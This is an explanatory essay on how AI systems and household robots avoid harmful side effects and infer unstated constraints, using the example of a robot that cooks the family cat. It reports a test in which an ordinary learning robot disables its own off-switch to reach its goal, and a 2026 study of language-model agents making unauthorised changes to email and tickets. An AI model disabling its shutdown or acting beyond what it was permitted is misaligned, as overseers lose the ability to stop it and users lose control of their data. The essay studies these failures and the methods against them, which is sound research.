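In a house with only a cat, which is alive or dead, and a vase, which is whole or broken, there are four possible states, and the robot can reach all of them at the start. If we ignore how many steps it takes to reach a state, breaking the vase puts two of the four out of reach, a change of 0.5. Breaking the vase and killing the cat leaves only one state within reach, a change of 0.75, so the second loss adds 0.25. But killing the cat alone also puts two states out of reach, so this measure gives the cat and the vase equal weight.

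In the box gridworld, relative reachability produced near-optimal behaviour with every baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call their gridworlds a proof of concept and say the exact measure is impractical in anything more complex, because it compares every state with every other.

Turner and colleagues measure change by the robot's ability to do other things. The designer supplies a set of extra goals, which the robot does not pursue. For each one, the robot estimates its attainable utility, meaning the best total score it could still achieve on that goal. The penalty compares these values after an action with the values after doing nothing:

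- penalty = sum, over the extra goals, of |attainable utility after the action − attainable utility after doing nothing|
- scale = sum, over the extra goals, of attainable utility after doing nothing
- total score = task score − λ × (penalty ÷ scale)

Here λ (lambda) has the same role as β. Suppose the extra goals are brushing the cat and washing up, and the robot could earn 10 points on each if it did nothing now. Cooking the cat would reduce the first value to 0, and the greasy roasting tin would reduce the second to 8. The penalty is 10 + 2 = 12, which is divided by the scale of 20, so the robot loses 0.6 × λ.

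The extra goals in the experiments were much less sensible than these. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, usually 30 at a time, and the robot still became more careful. In one test, five were enough. Their explanation is that a robot's ability to reach one goal is usually linked to its ability to reach others, so preserving its options for arbitrary goals often preserves them for the right one too.

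Turner and colleagues ran five tests, in each of which the robot earned 1 point for its task and the researchers secretly deducted 2 for a side effect. An ordinary learning robot failed three of the tests by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling its own off-switch. It passed the other two because it neither put a rescued vase back on a belt nor stopped a pallet on its way to a person. The robot with the full attainable utility penalty passed all five. A robot using relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the off-switch and vase tests, though Turner and colleagues expected it to pass both if it used their own baseline and penalised gains in ability as well as losses.

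The off-switch test comes closest to the cooked cat because disabling the switch was a means to the robot's goal. Unless the robot disabled it within two steps, it would shut down before it could reach the goal. The robot with the full penalty, which counted gains as well as losses in its ability to achieve extra goals, left the switch alone and gave up the task. Disabling the switch would have kept it running, making it better able to achieve almost every extra goal than if it had done nothing. Gains have to count because the versions that penalised only losses disabled the switch. I would not expect the same result with a cat, because losing one affects far fewer of a robot's abilities than being shut down.

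If the penalty is too large, the robot stops working altogether. In these tests, reaching the goal ended the run and reduced every attainable utility to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the robot's score for reaching it was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the robot never went to the goal.

### The penalty at the dinner table

Suppose the designer penalizes the robot that chooses between five dinners for irreversible loss. The penalty is β for each animal in the house that dies.

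| Plan | Score before penalty | Score after penalty | With β = 3 | With β = 5 | Family's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook the cat | 8 | 8 − β | 5 | 3 | −992 |
| Cook the child's rabbit | 7 | 7 − β | 4 | 2 | −793 |
| Cook the hen | 6 | 6 − β | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Order a delivery | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Serve crackers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Once β exceeds 4, the robot orders a delivery and all the animals live. But no value of β makes it cook the hen instead of the cat. The penalty lowers both scores by the same amount, so the cat stays 2 points ahead. Like a ban on cooking any animal that lives in the house, the penalty applies equally to pets and animals kept for food.

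A β of 5 is also safe only while the shop is open. If the shop closes, cooking the cat scores 3 and serving crackers scores 2, so the robot cooks the cat. If the cupboard is also empty and doing nothing scores 0, β must exceed 8 for the robot to spare the cat. With β that high, the robot won't cook the hen either, so the children go hungry.

This penalty already reflects a judgment about what matters, because it counts only animals that live in the house. A stricter measure of irreversible change would also penalize the robot for the crackers, since eating them can't be undone, and for any chicken in the delivery. Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly argue that penalties for departing from a baseline may discourage good side effects as well as bad ones, because they don't account for people's preferences. A robot that wiped down a dirty table while cooking might be penalized for it.

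Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, with weights the robot could learn from people. If the loss of a pet counted in full and the loss of the hen counted for nothing, any β above 2 would make the robot cook the hen. But those weights describe the family's values, and a general penalty was meant to protect things without such a description.

Turner and colleagues suggest using the robot's earlier jobs as the extra goals. A robot that had learned to brush the cat and play with the rabbit would lose points for cooking either. It would also lose points for cooking the hen if it had learned to feed her, so past jobs are only a rough guide to what the family values.

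Defenders of these penalties can reply that caution can be worthwhile even if the robot can't tell a pet from food. Ordering a delivery instead of cooking the hen loses the family 2 points, while cooking the cat instead loses them 998. Suppose the designers think the objective is probably right, but there is some chance that it will make the robot cook the cat. If that chance is greater than about one in 500, it is worth setting β high enough to guarantee a delivery. Turner and colleagues similarly describe λ as loosely expressing how wrong the designer thinks the objective might be.

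They also see setting an objective as a repeated process, in which designers watch what the robot does and correct it. If the robot is too cautious tonight, the family can tell it tomorrow that the hen is for eating, but no correction will bring back a cooked cat. I find this argument for caution persuasive for a robot that has decent alternatives, as this one does on most nights, but less so for a robot whose work is mostly irreversible, such as cooking with eggs or throwing out old food.

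### Side effects in today's software agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects in language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to operate software for someone. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, it specified which changes the user had authorised and counted any others as collateral damage. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on a linked internal ticket.

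Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of the 2,211 runs. They also did so in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, and a test that checked only for success would have missed those changes. Rates ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. More than half of the cases came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two messages matched the description. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they often guessed. These figures measure breaches of permission, and some of the changes may have done no harm.

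A list of authorised changes can let the robot cook the hen and not the cat, which β cannot do. But someone has to write the list, and people don't always agree on what a request permits. When three annotators judged a sample of the agents' changes, they reached a clear majority in 78 cases, which matched the benchmark's verdict in 72 of them. They could not settle some of the other cases.

The study also included a smaller test on 115 tasks. Instructions to confirm changes before making them reduced collateral damage by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but also reduced the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points.

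*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) extends the idea of a side effect to reading. In its tests, an agent that looks at something can lose the option of changing it later, and cannot undo this within the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts an older method, the attainable utility penalty, to language-model agents. It increases the penalty's weight after a bad outcome and relaxes it after good ones, to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen limit. Because it controls a long-run rate, this approach is better suited to frequent small mistakes than to a single irreversible one, such as killing a family's only cat.

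### Learning from the people who live with the robot

Saisubramanian and colleagues take a different approach, in which the robot learns what its owners mind. They classify negative side effects along several lines:

- **Severity.** Side effects range from tolerable to catastrophic, and how bad one is depends partly on the user.
- **Avoidability.** A side effect is avoidable if the robot has some way of completing its task without it. A robot that has to push a box across a room can go round a small rug, but not round one that covers the whole floor.
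- **Timing.** Some side effects appear immediately after a single action, as when the vase breaks. Others depend on a series of actions, as when the robot opens the door, walks away and loses the cat.
- **Effect on the task.** Some side effects stop the robot from finishing its job, and others, like dirt on the rug, do not.

These methods are for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, appear immediately and don't stop the robot from finishing its task. The robot first collects feedback, which can be penalties, approval of particular actions, corrections or demonstrations. It can also learn by exploring, though it could harm the cat that way. It then trains a model to predict the penalty in situations where it has no feedback, and plans again with the predicted penalties included.

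The robot still puts the task first, but the designer sets the slack, which is how far the robot may fall short of its best possible task score to reduce side effects. In the dinner example, the slack can matter more than how well the robot has learned. Suppose it has learned perfectly how much the family would mind losing each animal. With no slack, it must cook the cat, because that dinner has the top score of 8. With a slack of 1, it may also consider the rabbit, which has a smaller penalty, so it cooks the rabbit. It can choose the hen only with a slack of 2. This case is harsher than those the method is meant for. Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to estimate the minimum slack a robot needs to avoid a side effect.

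Feedback works much better if the robot can generalise from it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, tested this in a simulated room where a robot pushed a box and lost points if it dirtied a rug or knocked over a vase. When the robot only stopped doing what people had disapproved of, it did no better than with no feedback, because it often switched to something just as bad. It did better when it used the feedback to predict which other actions people would dislike.

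More recent work looks at how to collect the feedback. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method that chooses both the situations to ask about and the form of the question, taking into account how much effort an answer takes and how likely the person is to give one. Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2025) tested the method with people and a physical robot and report that it sped up learning.

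Owners can also change the room instead of the robot, which Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call environment shaping. For example, owners can move the vase into a corner or put a protective sheet over the rug. In the simulation, a person who had watched at most five of the robot's journeys could choose a change that prevented the side effect. Many of these changes leave the robot's plan as it was, because the plan never depended on the vase or the bare rug. But the robot's plan to cook the cat does depend on her, so if the family shuts her in a bedroom, the robot cooks the rabbit instead, just as it does under a ban on cooking the cat.

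Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also asked people how much they would tolerate a household robot's side effects, such as spraying water on the wall while it cleaned the floor. In 180 valid responses, about 77 percent were willing to tolerate them, and the average tolerance was 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 52 percent said the side effects would not affect their trust in the robot's abilities, while 34 percent said their trust might suffer if the problem continued. Around three quarters were willing to put down a protective sheet, and 64 percent of those would pay $10 for one.

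Tolerance depended on how bad the side effect was. In a parallel survey about self-driving cars, 88 percent would accept a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57 percent would accept hard braking at stop signs. Neither survey included a side effect as serious as losing a pet.

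## Constraints that nobody states

An implicit constraint is a limit that the person giving a task assumes but does not state. Owners who tell a robot that it should have gone round the rug are stating such a limit only after the robot has crossed it. "Not from the cat" is an implicit constraint on "make dinner". Parents who leave it out aren't being careless, because nobody could state every such limit. Logic, ordinary conversation and contract law each help to explain why, and they suggest different places where a robot might look for the missing limits.

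### Misreading the words

A robot can also ruin dinner by misunderstanding the request. In a letter to Times Higher Education, the food researcher Hillary Shaw retells a joke about an owner who is expecting guests and asks his intelligent robot to lay the table, dust the dining room, put the radiators on, prepare four chickens, cut the vegetables and feed the cat. He comes home to four chickens dressed up and seated in a dining room covered in two inches of dust. The table is in pieces on the floor with the radiators on top of it, and there are no vegetables left in the house.

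This robot repeatedly picks the wrong sense of a word, and its owner can point to each word it got wrong. The parent in Russell's story cannot, because that robot understood "dinner", "children" and "hungry" and served a nutritious meal. It lacked a constraint against cooking the cat, which none of those words expressed.

We can tell the two faults apart by asking whether the owner could have prevented the mistake by rewording the request. The joke robot's owner could have said "Remove the dust from the dining room." No rewording of "make dinner" excludes the cat, so the parent would have to add a constraint. A robot that understood English perfectly would therefore avoid the joke robot's mistake but could still cook the cat.

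A robot told to "feed the cat" could misread the instruction, or understand it but miss an unstated constraint. Shaw remarks that, fortunately for the cat, the owner did not specify whom to feed her to, and a robot that fed her to someone would be making the first mistake. A robot that gave her a week's food at one sitting would be making the second.

### Too many effects and too many exceptions

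In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a robot called R1 whose spare battery is in a locked room, on a wagon that also holds a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out to save the battery. It has the information that the bomb is on the wagon but does not infer that the bomb will come out too. Its designers then build R1D1, which works out the consequences of a plan before acting. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The next model, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones. Its bomb explodes while it is still listing the thousands of consequences it has decided to ignore.

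The robots illustrate the frame problem in its broad sense. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term for a narrower difficulty in programs that use logic to predict what will be true after an action. Such a program needs rules for what stays the same, for example that a blue block is still blue after someone moves it. A single rule that blue things stay blue would fail, because people sometimes paint them. So the programmer ends up writing a rule for every pair of action and fact. A home robot with 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact would need 100,000 rules, most of them stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

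Programmers tried the shortcut of assuming that an action changes only what its description mentions. As Dennett points out, a robot that carries a plate of turkey to the table would then expect the turkey to stay in the kitchen. He doubts that people store such facts as a list. A person making a midnight snack relies on trillions of facts, such as that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, yet finds the few that matter in time to act. A robot could have the same knowledge and still fail to find the relevant facts.

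The kitchen robot foresees that the cat will die, and its plan depends on that, so it does not share R1's fault. Its problem is closer to R2D1's, because it has to know which consequences matter. Roasting the cat warms the kitchen, uses electricity, dirties a tin, frees some space on the sofa and ends the cat's life. Physics alone does not identify the cat's death as the important effect. The frame problem explains why nobody can go through all the effects in advance, but even a perfect solution to it would only improve the robot's predictions.

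In *Circumscription*, McCarthy (1980) illustrates the qualification problem with a rule for crossing a river by rowboat. The rule would have to require oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and however long the list of requirements gets, anyone can think of something else that could go wrong. He also imagines giving someone the puzzle about three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat for two. The solver proposes walking to a bridge. Told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver replies that "they don't say there isn't a bridge". After bridges are ruled out, the solver suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse.

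A robot that cooks the rabbit after its owners forbid it to cook the cat follows the same pattern. McCarthy lists things that stop a plan from working, while the family needs to list things that make a working plan unacceptable, but both lists grow without end. A parent who has ruled out cooking the cat, the rabbit and the classmate's guinea pig still hasn't told the robot not to take food from the neighbour's freezer.

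McCarthy's remedy was to have a program assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has, so it treats a boat as usable unless those facts imply that something is wrong with it. A new fact can then cancel an earlier conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. *Common Sense Reasoning*, part of McCarthy's 1983 lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, gives an everyday example. If you know that a friend has a car, you may decide to ask for a ride. You drop the idea when you hear that the car is being repaired, and return to it when you learn that the car will be ready in half an hour.

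This kind of reasoning saves the cat if the robot assumes that nothing in the house is food unless some fact makes it food. If the robot instead assumes that it may use any ingredient unless some fact forbids it, it treats the parent's silence about the cat as permission. McCarthy's lecture describes a database that relies on the first kind of assumption. It records that birds and airplanes can fly, and because it leaves camels out, the program concludes that they can't. Someone can later add that penguins are an exception without changing the existing entries.

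With a food database built like this, the robot would cook the hen but leave the cat and the rabbit alone. Once the youngest child had named the hen, a parent could add her as an exception. The robot would also refuse to cook an unfamiliar vegetable, which is a small loss. But the same caution would severely limit the robot if the programmer also applied it to actions, because the robot could not open a drawer until somebody had listed that as allowed. Someone who knows what families care about still has to choose the assumption for each kind of question.

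McCarthy also points out that a puzzle, by convention, has no bridge unless the text mentions one, whereas a person on a real riverbank would treat the absence of a bridge as only a guess. A program could act on such a guess at once or look for more facts first, and looking first is clearly better when the action is irreversible.

### What a cooperative listener fills in

The philosopher Paul Grice explained why speakers leave so much out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he started from the observation that conversations are usually cooperative to some degree. Under his Cooperative Principle, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. Under his more specific maxims, they should be truthful and relevant, and give as much information as the purpose requires and no more.

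A parent who told a babysitter "make dinner, but not from the cat" would be giving more information than the babysitter needed. She might wonder whether the last babysitter had tried it, whether the parent thought she would, or why the parent had mentioned the cat and not the rabbit. Listeners assume that a remark has a point, so stating an obvious constraint can mislead them, and speakers normally leave it out.

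A speaker can also cancel what a listener would otherwise infer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A parent who keeps rabbits for the table can say "make dinner, and use the rabbit if you like". The addition removes the assumption that the rabbit should not be cooked without contradicting the request, much as a new fact removes a conclusion in McCarthy's logic.

McCarthy's lecture gives the example of a customer who hires someone to build a bird cage. If the builder leaves off the top and the customer refuses to pay because the bird might fly away, a judge will side with the customer. But if the cage has a top and the customer refuses to pay the full price because the bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, unless the customer had mentioned that the bird couldn't fly. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, McCarthy treats this as a convention of communication, under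 which people don't have to mention the normal case but must mention a relevant exception. By that convention, a family with an ordinary pet cat doesn't have to tell the robot not to cook it, but a family willing to eat their cat would have to say so.

Grice's account has two weaknesses as a guide for robots. First, a listener can fill in only what they already know, so a robot that had never learned how people feel about pets could follow every maxim and still infer nothing about the cat. Second, the account concerns what speakers mean, and the parent was not thinking about the cat, so it is a little strained to claim that she meant to rule out cooking it. The judge's ruling in the bird cage case avoids this second difficulty because it does not depend on what the customer was thinking.

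### Implied terms

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot's objective to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker earns for every action in every situation, but economists and lawyers have long accepted that nobody can write one. The parties can't foresee everything, and trying to foresee more may take more effort than it is worth. Some conditions are too hard for a court to check. Sometimes the parties expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Even a simple contract such as "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

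Contracts still work because courts and custom fill the gaps with implied terms, which bind the parties even though they are unwritten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield return to the robot that knocks over a vase while moving boxes, and replace it with a human worker. Her contract pays her for each box and does not mention vases. She still walks round a vase in her way, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or harm her reputation, and she would probably feel guilty or ashamed. She reads the contract as if it penalised her for breaking the vase.

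Custom also limits what an employer can add in this way. The worker can expect a court to hold her to reasonable duties, such as not breaking things, but not to unreasonable ones, such as finishing the job after the employer has locked her out.

This improves on Grice's account in one respect, because an implied term applies even if neither side thought of it. It also traces the missing constraints to the community's view of what is acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want robots that can predict whether people would judge an action wrong in its context, and that lose points for actions people would condemn. They do not suggest programming all of a community's norms into a robot, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract.

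Suppose the robot choosing between the five dinners predicts a 99 percent chance that people would condemn it for cooking the cat, 90 percent for the rabbit and 5 percent for the hen. It multiplies each chance by 20 points and subtracts the result from that dinner's score. The cat dinner now scores 8 − 19.8 = −11.8, the rabbit 7 − 18 = −11 and the hen 6 − 1 = 5. The delivery still scores 4, so the robot cooks the hen. The simple impact penalty for each animal's death could not produce this result at any strength, because it took the same number of points off the hen and cat dinners. The choice still depends on the number of points, since at 100 instead of 20 the hen would score 1 and the robot would order the delivery.

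A human worker has reasons to care about condemnation, including wages, reputation and guilt, but a robot has none unless someone builds in a substitute. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that outside penalties such as lost business would be hard to transfer to machines, and propose copying the way people internalise criticism. They cite evidence that young children spontaneously object when someone breaks the rules of a game they have just learned, and that children between two and three understand that rules can depend on context.

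Community norms are also a poor guide to what is particular to one household. A hen that the neighbours regard as food is a pet to the child who has named her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning a community's norms and learning a person's preferences as separate research problems, and a home robot would need to solve both. Courts also usually rule after the event. A builder can put a top on the cage and a mover can pay for the vase, but damages cannot bring back the family's cat.

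### What a robot can infer from the house

A family's house contains evidence about the family's preferences. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) describe chores as changes that make a house suit its owners better, and point out that most other changes would make it worse. Because the family has already spent years arranging the house, a new robot could learn something about what they want by working out how the house came to be as it is.

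Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this idea into an algorithm:

1. The robot considers different values that the owners might have.
2. For each, it works out how people with those values would probably have behaved before it arrived. It assumes that they choose almost at random between options that are about equally good, but nearly always take an option that is much better than the rest.
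3. It calculates how likely such people would be to leave the house in its present state.
4. It adopts the values that make the present state most likely, allowing for any prior expectations about them, and adds the resulting score to the score for its task.

The calculation in the third step is:

probability of the present state, given the values = sum, over all pasts that end in this state, of the probability of that past, given the values

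Suppose the robot finds a full bowl of cat food on the kitchen floor. Cats empty their bowls, so somebody must have filled this one recently. If a family that cared about the cat would leave a full bowl on 90 evenings out of 100, and an indifferent family on 10, a full bowl is nine times as likely in the caring family. A robot that started out thinking the two kinds of family equally likely should now be 90 percent sure that this one cares. The inference works only because the robot knows that cats eat. A carpet would stay on the floor whether or not anyone cared about it, so its presence is much weaker evidence that the family values it.

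The full bowl shows that the family wants the cat alive for now, but people also feed animals they intend to eat, and the hen's feeder is full too. The robot needs other evidence to tell whether the cat is a pet or food, such as a collar, a basket by the radiator or the cat's age. A cat that has lived in the house for twelve years has been there for about 4,380 evenings. If the family had a one in 1,000 chance of cooking her each evening, her chance of surviving that long would be only about one in 80.

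Shah and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, one of which had an easy and a hard version. They compared the method with a robot that followed only its stated task, one that also lost points for any change from the starting state's features, and one that used relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

| Test | Stated task only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the starting state |
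|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Collecting apples | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Batteries, easy version | Passed | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Passed |
| Batteries, hard version | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Vase far from the person's route | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

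In the vase test, a person had crossed the room without breaking a vase. The robot inferred that she disliked broken vases and went around this one. The toy train moved along a track and broke if the robot stepped on it. The robot penalized for any change stepped on it immediately, because a broken train stops moving. In the apple test, the robot had no stated task. It saw two apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that someone wanted apples, and picked more.

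Unlike an impact penalty, this method can lead a robot to do useful work that its reward leaves out, as the battery test shows. A toy train stopped unless it got a new battery every ten steps, and in the hard version the robot earned points only for standing by a door. Both impact penalties discouraged changing the battery because that is an irreversible side effect. The robot that used this method saw that the train was running and one battery was missing, and it kept the train supplied. A home robot that reasoned this way might refill the cat's bowl without being asked.

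It reached that result partly because it also wrongly concluded that the person disliked batteries. The evidence fit both a person who wanted the train to run and one who wanted to get rid of batteries. By the same reasoning, a robot might see a half-empty bag of cat food and conclude that the family dislikes cat food.

The failure in the last test matters most for the cat. The vase stood on the robot's route but nowhere near the person's, so she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. The robot learned nothing from the unbroken vase and walked through it. It would learn just as little from a living cat if the family has always had food in the house. Nobody has had a reason to cook the cat, so its survival does not show what the family would want on the first night with an empty fridge, which is when the robot needs to know.

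The robot did better in another version, where it did not know where the person had started and considered every possible starting point. Some routes from those points would have broken the vase, so the intact vase counted as evidence again, and the robot avoided it. Similarly, a home robot could consider that the fridge might have been empty before. But in the ordinary vase test, the same change weakened the penalty for breaking the vase, because many of the added routes never came near it.

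The robot also has to assume how long people have been acting in the house. It learned little when the assumed period was too short. When the period was too long, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at inferring tasks, because gathering only two apples in 100 steps suggested that the person did not want them much. Shah and colleagues report that when the assumed period was wrong, performance declined gradually towards that of a robot following its stated task alone. They reasonably count this as doing no harm, but a family's robot that followed only its stated task would still cook the cat.

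Inferred values also tend to favour leaving the house as it is, whereas any request requires the robot to change something. Shah and colleagues add the score for the inferred values to a weighted score for the stated task. If that weight is too high, the robot will still sacrifice the cat for dinner. They suggest the robot could instead tell the person about the conflict and ask.

Some preferences leave no trace of this kind. People want oxygen in the air, but they did not put it there, so the robot would not infer that they want it. A more practical limit is that the researchers supplied the features the robot could have preferences about, such as the number of broken vases. If a programmer forgot to include living pets, the robot could study the cat's bowl, collar and basket and still be unable to represent that the cat matters. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner,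 Shah and colleagues (2021) reduced this dependence by having the system learn its own features and learn to simulate human actions backwards. It could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot. This is a considerable advance on gridworlds, but the simulator is still much simpler than a real kitchen.

### Writing the constraints down

People can't state every constraint with each request, so a manufacturer might write the important ones into the robot permanently, as some developers still try to do. McCarthy's short story *The Robot and the Baby* (2004) imagines a world in which household robots are common and the law restricts them heavily. Legislators fear that children will come to regard robots as people, so the robots look like giant metal spiders and have slightly repellent voices. They may not speak to children under eight or look after babies except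 in an emergency.

Robot R781 works for a mother who is addicted to alcohol and crack and neglects her 23-month-old son, Travis. He is cold and barely drinks, and R781 reads that he will die without human love. The mother has ordered it not to call child welfare. When it asks her to attend to him, she tells the robot to love him itself.

R781 gives numerical values to the possible results, and its diary includes these:

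- Travis dies: −0.883
- A person comes to believe that a robot is a person: −0.900
- The robot informs the authorities about something its owner said or did: −1.02
- The robot simulates love for Travis: 0.902

R781 doesn't call for help because privacy campaigners have persuaded the authorities to make that count as worse than the baby's death. Under its rules, passing for a person also counts as slightly worse than letting him die. The result changes only when the mother, in an outburst, orders R781 to love the baby. Robots can't love, so R781 takes the order non-literally and decides to simulate love. This gives the action a value of 0.902, which outweighs the penalty for imitating a person by 0.002. R781 wraps itself in a blanket, makes a face like a Barbie doll's and adopts a woman's voice, and Travis drinks his bottle.

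R781 interprets its instructions sensibly, unlike the robot that dusted the dining room, but its written constraints cause trouble. After the mother throws it and the baby out, it refuses to hand him to the police because she has not authorised them to touch him. It also won't play her orders to them until they assure it that no ladies or children are present. Each restriction had a purpose or at least a supporter, but nobody had considered their combined effect in a home like this one.

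The manufacturer finds no malfunction in R781. Raising the robot's penalty for imitating a human by 0.05, to 0.950, would prevent any repetition, but a baby in Travis's position would then die. An expert committee splits over whether to recommend the change. The manufacturer also warns that R781 will drop the baby "like a hot potato" as soon as it calculates that he will survive without it, because the rule against imitating people will then outweigh everything else. The committee votes 10 to 5 to order R781 to continue.

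The story's arithmetic illustrates a problem with fixed rules, though a comic story is not evidence about real robots. R781's constraints look like prohibitions, but each has a numerical weight, and the robot breaks it when something else outweighs it. The people who set those weights were thinking about children's attachments and owners' privacy, not about a dying baby. If the ban on imitating people had been absolute, R781 would have obeyed it and Travis would have died.

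### When a constraint gives way

The makers of R781 foresaw one emergency and programmed it to carry babies out of burning buildings. A fire also changes ordinary domestic limits. A robot should normally not break windows, wake the baby or enter the parents' bedroom at night, but parents would want it to break a window if a fire made that necessary. A family that has never stated these limits will not have stated the exceptions either.

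Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also vary the vase example. The mover may have to knock the vase over to meet a deadline. The boxes may contain medical equipment for trauma patients, so that nobody cares about a vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that in many settings people cannot easily say whether breaking the vase is acceptable.

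It often helps to ask what a constraint protects. A broken window costs money and lets in the cold, but neither matters much during a fire. The constraint against cooking the cat protects the cat, and a fire gives nobody a reason to cook her, so that constraint still holds. That doesn't make it absolute. A family snowed in for weeks without food might set it aside, but one evening's hunger is far less serious. Deciding how much to give up to save a pet means trading one value against another.

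Making a constraint absolute is hard. A programmer might give the cat's death an infinite penalty, but almost every plan carries some tiny chance of killing her, and an infinite penalty multiplied by a tiny chance is still infinite. In a fire, she might run under a car if the robot opened the front door, or burn if it kept the door shut. Both options would be infinitely bad, so the robot would have no way to choose between them.

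A rule about the robot's plans avoids this problem. "Never choose a plan that uses a pet as an ingredient" restricts what the robot sets out to do, not the risk of accidents, so the robot can still open the door. The rule covers the case of the cooked cat because her death is a step in the plan. It would not protect her if the robot left a door open by mistake, and it works only if the robot can recognise a pet.

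Whether such a rule should allow exceptions depends on how often they would be justified and how often the robot would wrongly think so. Suppose that cooking a pet would be right on one evening in a million, and that a robot allowed to judge for itself would wrongly do it on one evening in 10,000. It would cook 100 pets by mistake for each justified case, so a rule without exceptions is better. Breaking a window is different, because emergencies that justify it are more common and a window broken by mistake is cheap to repair. These numbers are hard to estimate beforehand. McCarthy's legislators, for example, presumably thought that a robot would never have a good reason to pass for a person.

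## Trading one family value against another

Russell's remark that the cat's sentimental value outweighs her nutritional value suggests that the two can be measured on the same scale. A robot that maximises a score treats values this way, converting them all into points and adding them up. But a family may not hold its values in that form, and a robot that wrongly assumes it does could behave well for years and then do something unforgivable in an unusual situation.

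The remark also doesn't quite describe the robot's choice, which is between dinners. The robot should count only the cat's nutritional advantage over the next best dinner, and that advantage grows as the alternatives run out. A family can truthfully say that the cat matters more than dinner in an ordinary week, but the robot can't infer from this what they would want in a famine.

"Sentimental value" usually means the worth a thing has because of its history with particular people. A grandmother's watch has sentimental value that an identical watch from a shop lacks. A robot therefore could not tell from the cat's age, weight and health that she matters more than another cat, because the evidence lies in her history with the family. Replacing her with a similar cat from a shelter would not make up for the loss either. But the phrase fits a cat less well than a watch, because a cat has interests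 of her own.

### A price, a constraint or no common scale

"Outweighs" could mean that the cat's value to the family is very large but finite. They would give her up for a large enough benefit, but no ordinary dinner comes close. It could also mean that sparing her is a constraint, so that a better dinner never counts as a reason to cook her. Or it could be a loose way of talking about values that have no common scale, so that neither outweighs the other and they aren't equal either. On an ordinary evening, the cat is safe if the robot follows either of the first two readings, and probably safe if it knows that the two values can't be compared and leaves the decision to the parents. In harder cases, the three readings can lead to different decisions.

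Suppose the family is starving. If the cat's life has a finite value, the value of a meal rises with the family's hunger until it exceeds that value, and they eat her. Under an absolute constraint against killing her, they starve even though she could feed them. Few people would ask that of a family, so this case favours giving the cat's life a finite value.

Suppose that the family is well fed and the robot values the cat at 1,000 points. A stranger offers to buy her for enough money to make each of the next 501 dinners 2 points better. The total gain is 1,002 points, so a robot that only compares totals sells the cat. Most families would be appalled, because none of those dinners meets a need that could justify losing her. A fixed value for the cat fails because enough small benefits can always add up to more.

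A constraint with an exception for emergencies handles both cases. Only something as serious as starvation can lift the constraint, so slightly better dinners can't justify breaking it, however many there are. The manufacturer would still have to define an emergency, and a family could disagree with the definition.

A constraint works less well for the hen that the youngest child has named. If the robot gives the hen's life a weight, that weight can rise gradually as the child grows attached to her. A constraint needs a moment when she stops being food and becomes a pet, and there may not be one. The child might name her on Friday, ignore her for two weeks and then cry when she goes missing. If naming a hen were enough to protect her, a child could also name all twenty in an afternoon, and the family could no longer eat the hens the parents had bought for food. Even a robot that treated strong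 attachment as a constraint would have to judge how strong the attachment was.

In the last case, a child is allergic to a cat that the whole family loves. If the allergy is dangerous, the family has to find the cat a new home. If the child only sneezes, the parents may feel that neither keeping the cat nor giving her away is better. Philosophers test whether such options are equal by improving one of them slightly. If the options were exactly equal, an air filter that made the child sneeze a little less would make keeping the cat the better choice. If the parents are still torn, the options were not equal, and perhaps there is no common scale for comparing them. A sceptic can reply that the parents have a common scale but are unsure where each option falls on it.

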